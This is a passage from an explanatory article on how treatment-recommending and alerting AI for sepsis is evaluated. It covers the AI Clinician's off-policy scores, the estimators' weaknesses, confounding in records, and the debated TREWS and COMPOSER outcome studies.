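In the worked case with two groups, τ is 30 percentage points for group A and 5 for group B, so a doctor who ranked patients by benefit would treat group A first. Estimating benefit from ordinary records requires the same assumptions. Randomisation removes the confounding, but few trials are large enough to show how benefit differs between patients. The estimated difference in benefit between two equal halves of a trial has twice the statistical uncertainty of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself.

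Balcarcel and colleagues do not think every model has to account for treatment effects. A score that only describes risk, for example to compare how ill the patients of two hospitals are, can ignore them as long as it does not influence care. Once doctors use the score to choose treatments, hospitals have to judge it by the outcomes of those choices, and ordinary records may not contain the necessary comparison. In the worked case, after doctors adopt the model's policy, the new records contain no treated patients from group A, so those records alone could not show that 30 more patients in the group would have lived with treatment.

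## Scoring treatment recommendations from past intensive-care records

Predicting a patient's risk under a given treatment is hard even when doctors make a single decision. In intensive care, they adjust fluids and drugs many times a day, and each dose affects the condition they treat next. A tool that recommends these doses follows a treatment policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each recorded patient state. Developers usually try to estimate how well the policy would work from records of patients whose doctors chose the treatments themselves. This is called off-policy evaluation.

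A tool that only predicted what treatment patients will receive would be easier to score. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early model that forecast intensive-care patients' fluid needs for their second day with 77.8% accuracy. But if doctors routinely give too much fluid, a model that matches their decisions will also recommend too much.

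### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician, whose advice doctors only partly followed in the dosing experiments, was meant to find better doses than doctors choose. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the series of actions that earns the highest long-term reward. They trained it on most of the 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis that they took from an older release of the Boston database, and tested it on the rest.

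The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 patient states. The researchers also divided the fluid given in each step and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each, with zero as the lowest, which made 25 possible treatment combinations. Each stay earned a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no rewards for earlier steps.

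Next, they counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each treatment. In an invented example, 60% of patients given treatment A move to a state worth 80 points and 40% move to one worth 20, so A is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 points. For treatment B, the shares are 30% and 70%, so B is worth 38 points and the program chooses A. A state's value depends on the treatments chosen later, so the program repeats the calculation across all states until its choices stop changing. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%.

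The AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors had given fairly often to patients in the same state. Without such a limit, the results can be dangerous. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that policies learned from the same database tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an approach doctors had hardly ever tried. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

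The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units. Doctors there had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, and called it "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

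### Reweighting the patients doctors treated

The 84.5 is an estimate for patients nobody treated with the policy. It comes from a version of importance sampling, which extends inverse probability weighting from one treatment decision to a series of them. In its basic form,

V(π) ≈ (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, with wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / μ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

- V(π) is the average outcome patients would have under the new policy π.
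- N is the number of patients in the records, and Σᵢ adds up over all of them.
- Gᵢ is the outcome of patient i, here +100 or −100 before discounting.
- sᵢₜ is the patient's state at step t, and aᵢₜ is the treatment the doctors gave.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the probability that doctors gave it.
- ∏ₜ multiplies the ratios for all the patient's steps, which gives the weight wᵢ.

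Suppose the new policy always gives one treatment in each state, and doctors gave the policy's choice half the time at a patient's first step and a quarter of the time at the second. A patient who received the policy's choice both times has a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8 and so counts as eight patients. A patient whose doctors chose something else at either step has a weight of zero.

The estimate is correct on average under three conditions. Doctors must have given each treatment the policy recommends at least sometimes, the analyst must know μ accurately, and there must be no unmeasured confounding. Even then, the average is over many data sets, and the estimate from a single one can be far off.

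### How many patients match

Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 19,418 patients with sepsis from the same Boston database. The records cover 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, independently at each step, the probability that a patient matches the policy throughout is

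0.5¹⁸ = 1/262,144.

The expected number of matching patients is 19,418 / 262,144 = 0.07. Most data sets of this size would contain no matching patients, and the basic estimate would then be zero regardless of how good the policy was.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy, which gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. The next table applies this softened policy to the example, assuming doctors' other choices were spread evenly over the 24 alternatives.

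| Steps at which doctors departed from the policy | Expected patients | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 219,000 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2,210 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.23 |
| 4 or more | 19,345 | 0.002 or less |

A typical data set would have no complete match and one patient with a single departure, who would carry about 90% of the total weight. Analysts measure this concentration with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of patients when all weights are equal. Here it would be about 1.2, out of 19,418 patients.

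In practice, agreement between doctors and the policy at one step makes agreement at the next more likely. A patient who is recovering well needs no vasopressor at 08:00, noon or 16:00, and doctors and the policy can easily agree on that all day. Complete matches are therefore likely to be much more common than one in 262,144, but this creates a different problem because most of them will be among patients who were never very ill.

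### Weighted and model-based estimates

If the example included one complete match, its weight of 219,000 would put the basic estimate about 1,100 points above or below zero, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real records of 19,275 patients. They randomly split the data 50 times, each time learning a policy from the training portion and estimating its value on the rest. The estimates from unweighted methods varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible values.

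Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients:

V(π) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The result is an average of real outcomes, so it always lies between −100 and +100. This version needs the same three conditions as the basic one, and it is biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the data grow. It also makes a bad estimate look reasonable. In the example, the policy would score about 96 if the patient with 90% of the weight survived and about −83 if that patient died. When 80% of patients survive, four out of five such data sets would make almost any policy look close to perfect.

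The AI Clinician's own score looks suspicious in this light. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion from value to mortality,

V ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m),

where m is the death rate, T the average number of steps and γ the discount, which was 0.99 for the AI Clinician. Stays in the Boston data had about 14 steps. With that length, the doctors' 56.9 points correspond to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital in the second database. The policy's 84.5 points correspond to 1.4%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor would have to prevent more than nine in ten deaths, which is far beyond any known treatment for sepsis. The average stay in the second database may have had a different length, but with ten steps the implied mortality would still be only about 3%. A more likely explanation is that survivors with large weights dominated the estimate.

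Model-based estimators don't use weights. The analyst builds a simulator from the counted transitions between states, has the new policy treat simulated patients and records how many survive. These estimates vary much less from sample to sample than weighted ones because every patient contributes to the simulator. They are correct only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next and the simulator correctly predicts the effects of treatments that doctors rarely gave. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the model-based estimates were around 70, even though a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50.

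A simulator that matches past records may still be wrong about what would have happened under different treatments. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that the team's transition model, run with doctors' treatments, predicted a mortality of 22.47%, when the actual figure was 22.5%. This close match is little evidence that the model is right about other doses, because a model can predict the course of an illness without having learned what the treatments do. Preliminary results in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* suggest that this is a real danger with sepsis, since adding data on the treatments patients received did not significantly improve a model's predictions of how their severity would change.

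Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and using weighted patients to correct its errors. This usually makes the estimate less variable. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the correction still depends on the effective sample size. When few patients have meaningful weights, the model's errors mostly remain.

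Gottesman and colleagues used past patient records to compare a learned policy with the doctors' own policy, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but this advantage disappeared under a weighted estimator that used no model. The typical scores of all four policies were close together, and all but the doctors' were very uncertain. Because the method couldn't clearly separate the doctors' care from random treatment, it can't establish that the learned policy is better than the doctors'.

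### States that mix different patients

All these estimators use a summary of the patient's record, which can create confounding even when the full record contains the information needed to adjust for it. Suppose one of the 750 states covers 100 stable patients and 100 who are deteriorating. Doctors can see the difference and give a vasopressor to 10 of the stable patients and 90 of the deteriorating ones. With the drug, 6% of stable patients and 30% of deteriorating patients die. Without it, 5% and 50% die.

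In the merged state, 27.5% of patients would die if nobody received the drug and 18% if everyone did. But 27.6% of treated patients died and only 9.5% of untreated ones, so the best policy seems to be to withhold the drug from everyone. Collecting a million more records with the same states would not correct this mistake.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, for a single decision, records merged in this way are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if the ratio π/μ for each treatment (the policy's probability of choosing it divided by the doctors') is the same for every patient history in the group. In the example, the ratio for withholding the drug is 1/0.9 for stable patients and 1/0.1 for deteriorating ones, so the condition fails. The paper's data come from online recommendations and an activity app, but the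 argument applies to any records that group people whom doctors treat differently.

Clustering also makes the advice unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same sepsis records into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on an average of 26% of treatments. When they used 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Different treatments can sometimes be equally good, but a doctor who receives one of these recommendations can't tell whether it reflects the patient or the algorithm's starting point.

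### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A graph in the 2018 paper showed that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built before choosing the best. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and asked how not treating septic patients could be better on average.

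Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates a policy of giving no drugs only on patients who received none, who are the healthiest. They said this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, and the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

The reply explains the odd result correctly, but the explanation weakens the main claim. The estimator gave a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for patients in shock, because the score was based on patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. The AI Clinician's score had the same basis. The higher vasopressor doses don't rule out this bias, because the program computed its doses from the transition model, and the researchers used the estimator only afterwards, to choose among finished policies.

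Jeter and colleagues also argued that the AI Clinician was barely evaluated on the hardest cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts fully against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the program's score if the program would have recommended other doses. With enough data this would not matter, because the score would include equally sick patients who did receive the recommended doses. A real data set may have no such patients. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that little can be inferred where the program and the doctors differ, but saw no sign that this favoured the program.

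On other points the developers had the better argument. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the program from 5,366 patients, all of whom received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, that it left out the important decision of whether to start a drug, and that one patient proves nothing. They also defended rewarding the program only for survival. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to learn to keep blood pressure up, but randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between higher and lower pressure targets in sepsis.

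The two sides also disagreed about how mortality varied with the gap between given and recommended doses. In the Boston data, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality, while in the second database the same shortfall made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed part of this discrepancy to the small size of the Boston test set, which had 3,417 patients compared with about 80,000 in the second database. They added that the graph averages the gap over each patient's stay, so someone who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having received the recommended dose. This caveat also applies to their own finding, from the same kind of graph, that mortality was lowest when doses matched. That finding may also reflect which patients were easy to treat.

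As evidence of safety, the developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, patients had received the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This means the program mostly recommended treatments that doctors already used, but 5% is a low threshold for evaluation. If patients pass through three states where doctors choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time, only one in 8,000 will receive it in all three. In the other 237 states, doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing.

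### When the state includes the response to treatment

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and return to normal with a vasopressor within one step, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor. The developers agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

If the state and the treatment come from the same four hours, the state includes events that happened after the treatment. This is ordinary leakage of future data, and it is a worse problem than a loss of detail. In an invented example, 200 patients' blood pressure drops at 08:30, and doctors give 100 of them, chosen at random, a vasopressor at 08:40.

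| | Pressure recovers by noon | Pressure stays low | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 60 patients, 57 survive | 40 patients, 24 survive | 81% |
| Not given the drug | 40 patients, 38 survive | 60 patients, 36 survive | 74% |

The drug raises survival by seven percentage points. But suppose the state for this step records whether blood pressure recovered between 08:00 and noon. With or without the drug, 95% of patients in the "recovered" state survive, as do 60% of those in the "low" state. The drug appears to have no effect because it improves survival only by moving patients from "low" to "recovered", and the state already includes that change.

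Importance sampling produces the same error. With these states, it estimates 77.5% survival both for always giving the drug and for never giving it. Testing on new patients does not reveal the error if the developers prepared the new records in the same way, because those states also include the response to treatment. That information is not available at the bedside, where nobody knows at 08:40 what the pressure will be at noon.

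Laboratory results can cause a smaller version of the same error. The Boston database records each result under the time staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for. The 2018 paper acknowledges this.

The usual remedy, pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous time interval, can reverse cause and effect, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) show in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. If a patient's glucose jumps at 09:00 and a nurse raises the insulin at 09:10, the insulin can appear to be a response to glucose levels before 08:00, and the jump to be its result. Among real intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, the order was reversed more than 70% of the time when a glucose measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same interval. Longer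 intervals made reversals more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

### A simulated trial of resampled records

To test whether these distortions affect care, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where they could try a bad policy without harming anyone. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal studies. A program acting as a competent clinician adjusted the patients' insulin at irregular intervals, and its decisions served as the records.

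The researchers then made copies of the records with regular intervals of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each version. One was designed to imitate the simulated clinician, and the other two to improve on it. Finally, they had the trained programs treat the virtual patients and compared the results with a retrospective forecast from a second model, which was trained on the same records to predict each program's total reward.

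| Records used for training | Result when treating virtual patients | Retrospective forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original, irregular timing | Both improving algorithms clearly beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Every ten minutes | At best a modest improvement | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour intervals | No improvement | Far too optimistic |
| Four-hour intervals | Worse than the simulated clinician with all three algorithms | Far too optimistic |

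Programs trained on four-hour intervals performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. Programs trained on two- and four-hour intervals were forecast to perform 1.5 to 3 times better than they did. A developer who saw only the forecast would have gone ahead with a program that treats patients worse than their doctor does.

This is stronger evidence than the criticism of any single sepsis model, because the researchers could see the true result. But it is a simulation of diabetes, where one measurement and one drug matter most. The intervals between decisions were also random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the effect may differ in sepsis. Resampling records in this way is very common, and 43 of 50 studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed used records prepared like this.

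### Shorter steps and unstable scores

Shorter time steps could address these problems but make off-policy evaluation harder. With one-hour steps, 72 hours contain 72 decisions instead of 18, and a patient's treatment has to match the policy at every one for the patient to keep a large weight.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Sun and Tang paired treatments with earlier measurements and adjusted the dose levels to the length of the step. They also tested each policy on data divided into other step lengths, because scores from different versions of the records would not be directly comparable.

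The best step length depended on how the learning algorithm estimated doctors' usual choices. When it used a fixed estimate based on similar patients, policies with one- or two-hour steps had the best and most stable scores overall. This is a good reason to question the four-hour steps that nearly all sepsis studies have adopted from the AI Clinician.

It is weaker evidence that shorter steps would help patients. To keep the scores usable, Sun and Tang capped the weights and evaluated a mixture that followed the learned policy 90% of the time and doctors' usual choices the other 10%. Both are sensible ways to steady an estimate, but the resulting score is for a policy somewhat closer to ordinary care than the one a hospital would install.

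Small technical choices can greatly change a policy's score. Gao trained a network to summarise each patient's history, then learned a treatment policy from the summaries. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1. The policy's estimated value was above 0.9 with a version of the network saved while training was stable, but about 0 with a later, unstable version, even though the patients and the policy-learning method were the same.

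Gao interprets this as a benefit of stable training, and unstable summaries probably do produce worse policies. But 9.2% of these patients died, so the value of the doctors' treatment was 0.908 − 0.092 = 0.82, ignoring any discount. A value above 0.9 implies that fewer than 5% would die, about half the actual rate. Gao also used the same kind of estimate to choose the best settings, so the highest score partly reflects luck.

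Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and argue in *Position* that the field needs to reassess how it uses reinforcement learning for treatment. They criticise studies for using inconsistent measures and for leaving out simple comparisons, such as a naive policy or a model that learns to copy doctors. The AI Clinician paper did include two naive policies, random treatment and no drugs, and the high score of the no-drugs policy alerted its critics.

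### Trying the advice outside the original records

Clinicians make many important decisions about sepsis before a patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined whether emergency departments record enough data for the AI Clinician to be useful there. As the title indicates, they found difficulties in transferring it. One likely obstacle is that the program needs 48 variables to assign a patient to a state, and staff have measured only some of them when a patient has just arrived. If software fills in the rest with typical values, the program may assign a patient in early shock to the same state as healthier patients.

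The experiments in which doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice used stored cases or a mannequin, so they measured what doctors prescribed, not whether patients survived. Research on other conditions has seldom gone beyond stored data and simulations. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, two used a simulator, and three tested their policies prospectively on people.

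## Unmeasured confounding in treatment records and deployment studies

Off-policy evaluation of tools such as the AI Clinician is reliable only if there is no unmeasured confounding, which can bias an estimate by more than the treatment's entire effect. Studies of deployed models have the same problem because staff decide which alerts to act on.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 patients look alike in the record, with similar ages, vital signs and laboratory results. Doctors can see that half are much sicker than the rest. A drug lowers the risk of death by five percentage points in everyone, from 50% to 45% in the sicker patients and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others.

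| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sicker patients | 800 | 360 (45%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 1,000 other patients | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 370 (37%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The record contains only the bottom row, in which treated patients die twice as often as untreated ones, so the drug seems to raise mortality by 19 percentage points. If doctors had assigned the drug at random, about 25% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones would have died.

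The error is 24 points. Sicker patients make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group, a gap of 0.6, and being sicker adds 40 points to the risk of death:

19 = −5 + 0.6 × 40.

Adjusting for age or blood pressure changes nothing, because the two groups do not differ in them. Finer states would help in the vasopressor example but not here, because even the full record does not distinguish these two groups.

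Doctors know many things about a patient that the record leaves out. They see how hard he is working to breathe and whether he can finish a sentence. His wife may tell them that he was walking the dog yesterday, or that he has barely left his bed for a month. Of two patients with the same blood pressure, one may be improving and the other getting worse, and an experienced nurse can often tell which is which. Some of this reaches the written notes, but rarely as a number that an analyst can adjust for.

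More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. With 2,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's apparent harm runs from about 15 to 23 points. With 200,000, it would run from 18.6 to 19.4. Another hospital's records would give a similar result if its doctors also treated the sickest patients first. To find the true effect, researchers would need to obtain different information, such as the doctor's rating of severity at the time of the decision, or assign the drug at random.

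### Bounding the error

When researchers cannot get that information, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far a hidden factor of a given strength could have moved the result. If they make no assumptions in the example, they must allow that anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 untreated patients would have died with the drug, and that anywhere from none to all of the treated patients would have died without it. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from 40.5 percentage points lower mortality to 59.5 points higher. For a yes/no outcome, such bounds are always 100 points wide, so they always include zero.

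Narrower bounds require assumptions about the hidden factor. Suppose that each patient either has it or lacks it, and that it changes the risk of death by the same amount with and without the drug. Then

true effect = observed difference − (p₁ − p₀) × d,

where p₁ is the share of treated patients with the factor, p₀ the share of untreated patients with it, and d the difference it makes to the risk of death. If the gap p₁ − p₀ is at most P in either direction, and d is at most D, the true effect lies between

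observed difference − P × D and observed difference + P × D.

An analyst who allowed for a gap of 0.6 and a difference of 40 points would conclude that the drug's effect lies between −5 and +43 points, a range that only just includes the true effect. An analyst who assumed that the hidden factor could be at most half as uneven and half as deadly would get 13 to 25 points, and would confidently but wrongly report that the drug kills people. The formula is correct in both cases, but analysts must use their judgement to set the limits on the hidden factor. Researchers often base these limits on the recorded factors, assuming that the hidden factor is not much more uneven than the most uneven recorded one.

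### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

A study can follow patients as they arrive and still be confounded if staff, rather than chance, determine which group each patient ends up in. The main example is the 2022 outcome study of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert that most clinicians answered. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the study analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they started antibiotics (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*).

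Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients but not for the other 2,657. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays. The adjustment included demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results including abnormal lactate, and measures of severity.

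All 6,877 patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study compared patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with those whose alerts were confirmed late or never. It did not estimate what would have happened without the system. Taj and colleagues rate it at serious risk of bias, because how quickly a clinician confirms an alert plausibly depends on how the illness is developing, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty.

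Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) made this objection in detail in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. Besides existing suspicion of sepsis, they point to crowded departments, late laboratory results and patients who are frail or hard to diagnose. Each of these can slow the response and raise the risk of death, so the analysis may attribute to TREWS the effects of good care that was already under way.

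To show how large this effect could be, they simulated an alert that could not help anyone. Using stored records from emergency departments in two health systems, they simulated repeated coin flips from each patient's arrival, and the alert fired at the first head. They then assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to a study arm, as if staff had responded promptly to the alert, and everyone else to a control arm. As in the TREWS study, they kept only septic patients who received their first antibiotic after the alert.

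| | Study arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| First health system: median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| First health system: deaths in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Second health system: median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Second health system: deaths in hospital | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The difference in deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and organ scores. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a patient had a lactate result at all.

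Within weeks, the TREWS researchers Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They argued that the experiment is circular because it makes the response depend almost entirely on lactate. Only patients with a lactate result could enter the coin-flip study arm, whereas 26% of the patients with promptly confirmed TREWS alerts had no lactate order beforehand. The researchers also doubted that clinicians would respond to random alerts at all.

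They then repeated their analysis with the missing factors added, including time of day, how busy the unit was, and whether staff had ordered lactate, blood cultures or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert. Such orders were more common before promptly confirmed alerts. The largest gap was for blood cultures, which staff had ordered for 70.1% of these patients and 51.4% of the others. The difference in mortality shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

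This is a good answer to the coin-flip experiment, because a similar adjustment eliminated the difference in that experiment, while about four fifths of the difference remained here. It does not settle the wider objection, because orders are only a rough sign of what a doctor thinks. Adams and colleagues accept that clinicians' suspicion "cannot be directly measured".

By the sensitivity formula, a hidden factor as uneven as the culture orders, with a gap of 0.187, would have to change the risk of death by 2.73 / 0.187 = 14.6 points to explain the whole remaining difference. That is a large effect, since the study's figures imply an average mortality of about 18%. But a change of 5.7 points would be enough to bring the confidence interval down to zero, and a factor such as frailty could easily matter that much. The bias could also run the other way. Nemati and colleagues point out that patients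 with prompt confirmation more often had high lactate (75% against 61%), so they may have been sicker in ways that hid part of a real benefit.

Antibiotic timing provides another check on the estimated benefit. Antibiotic orders came 1.85 hours sooner with prompt confirmation. At the rate that Seymour and colleagues found in New York, that difference would lower a mortality of 18% by about one percentage point. The other 1.7 points of the reported reduction would have to come from other parts of care, such as fluids and closer monitoring, or from confounding. Prompt responses to TREWS may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the reported reduction implies.

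Both sides had commercial interests. Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS. Of the five critics, Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a company, Healcisio, and four worked on a competing sepsis model, COMPOSER.

### From 3.3 points to "18% less likely to die"

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this kind of clearance, known as 510(k), means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It is not a finding that the device lowers mortality.

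CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reported that a study of more than 764,000 patient encounters had found septic patients 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts. TREWS monitored that many encounters, but the mortality analysis included only about a hundredth as many patients. CIDRAP also didn't mention that the comparison was with slower responses to the same alert. A hospital manager could easily conclude that installing TREWS prevents 18% of sepsis deaths.

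Even if the whole difference were causal, that figure would be far too high. Scientific American reported that the project included more than 17,000 septic patients, so the 4,220 with prompt confirmation were at most a quarter of them. If the others had about the same mortality, the reduction across all septic patients would be roughly 5%.

Some accounts also made the study design sound stronger than it was. Scientific American called the project a "trial", as did the later article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which states that it "showed reduced sepsis mortality". In medicine, readers usually take "trial" to mean that researchers assigned patients to groups. The same article contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model and suggests that TREWS did better largely because clinicians helped to design it. That may be true, but the article's evidence on Epic's model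 is mostly about predictive accuracy, while its evidence on TREWS is about patients whose doctors responded quickly, so this evidence cannot be used to rank the two systems.

When the TREWS alert fired, staff had already ordered a lactate test for 70% of the 6,877 patients in the mortality analysis, and blood cultures for 63%. This suggests that staff had probably begun to consider an infection in most of the patients behind the 18% figure, although company officials say TREWS is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The alert could still have sped up treatment, because none of these patients had started antibiotics, and the cleared version may be better than the one in the study.

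### Before and after

A before-and-after study counts every eligible patient in both periods, whether or not staff responded to the alert, so it avoids the main problem of the TREWS analysis. But its estimate of the model's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the periods, such as patients, staffing, seasons and record-keeping.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared all inpatients of one health system before and after clinicians could see the output of Epic's sepsis model. Both studies used data from the earlier period to forecast what would have happened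 without the alerts. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, reported on Epic's Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals, where a high score automatically summoned a rapid response team (critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards).

| Model and patients | Number in study | Mortality used for comparison | Mortality with the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, emergency patients with sepsis | 6,217 patients | 11.4% (forecast) | 9.5% |
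| Epic's sepsis model, all inpatients | 101,138 encounters | 1.82% (forecast) | 1.21% |
| Deterioration Index, high-risk inpatients | 23,132 patients | 23.1% (earlier patients) | 18.6% |

All three differences are large enough to matter if the alerts caused them, but each has other possible causes.

### COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from January 2021 to early December 2022 with 1,152 from the following five months. They estimated that COMPOSER had lowered mortality by 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which would mean 22 additional survivors. The estimate has two parts, because actual mortality in the earlier period was 10.3%:

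11.4 − 9.5 = (10.3 − 9.5) + (11.4 − 10.3)

1.9 = 0.8 + 1.1.

Mortality fell by only 0.8 points, a change that chance could easily produce with this many patients. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would have risen without the alerts. The forecasting model estimated a trend and a seasonal pattern from monthly figures, and adjusted for how busy the departments were and for patients' age, sex, other illnesses, organ scores, COVID-19 and hospital. Some rise was plausible, because the alerts ran from December to April and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model was fitted to about 23 months of data, which included each calendar month at most twice. If it overestimated the winter rise, it also overestimated how many lives the alerts saved.

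The number of patients who met the definition of sepsis also rose, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. As with ESM v2, the alerts may have caused some of these patients to meet the definition. If the extra patients were only mildly ill, they would lower the mortality rate even if the alerts saved no one. Deaths among septic patients stayed at about 0.75 a day. However, winter infections could also explain the extra cases. The median organ score and lactate at onset did not change, which is evidence against a large shift towards milder illness.

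The changes in treatment look too small to explain the estimated effect. The share of patients who received every recommended step of sepsis care was 53.4%, five percentage points above the forecast. That is about 58 more patients with complete care, of whom only six or seven would have died without it at the forecast mortality rate. Even if complete care had prevented all those deaths, about 15 of the estimated 22 additional survivors would remain unexplained. But the alert could also have helped in ways this measure misses, such as by speeding up antibiotics for patients whose care would have counted as complete, or as incomplete, with or without the alert.

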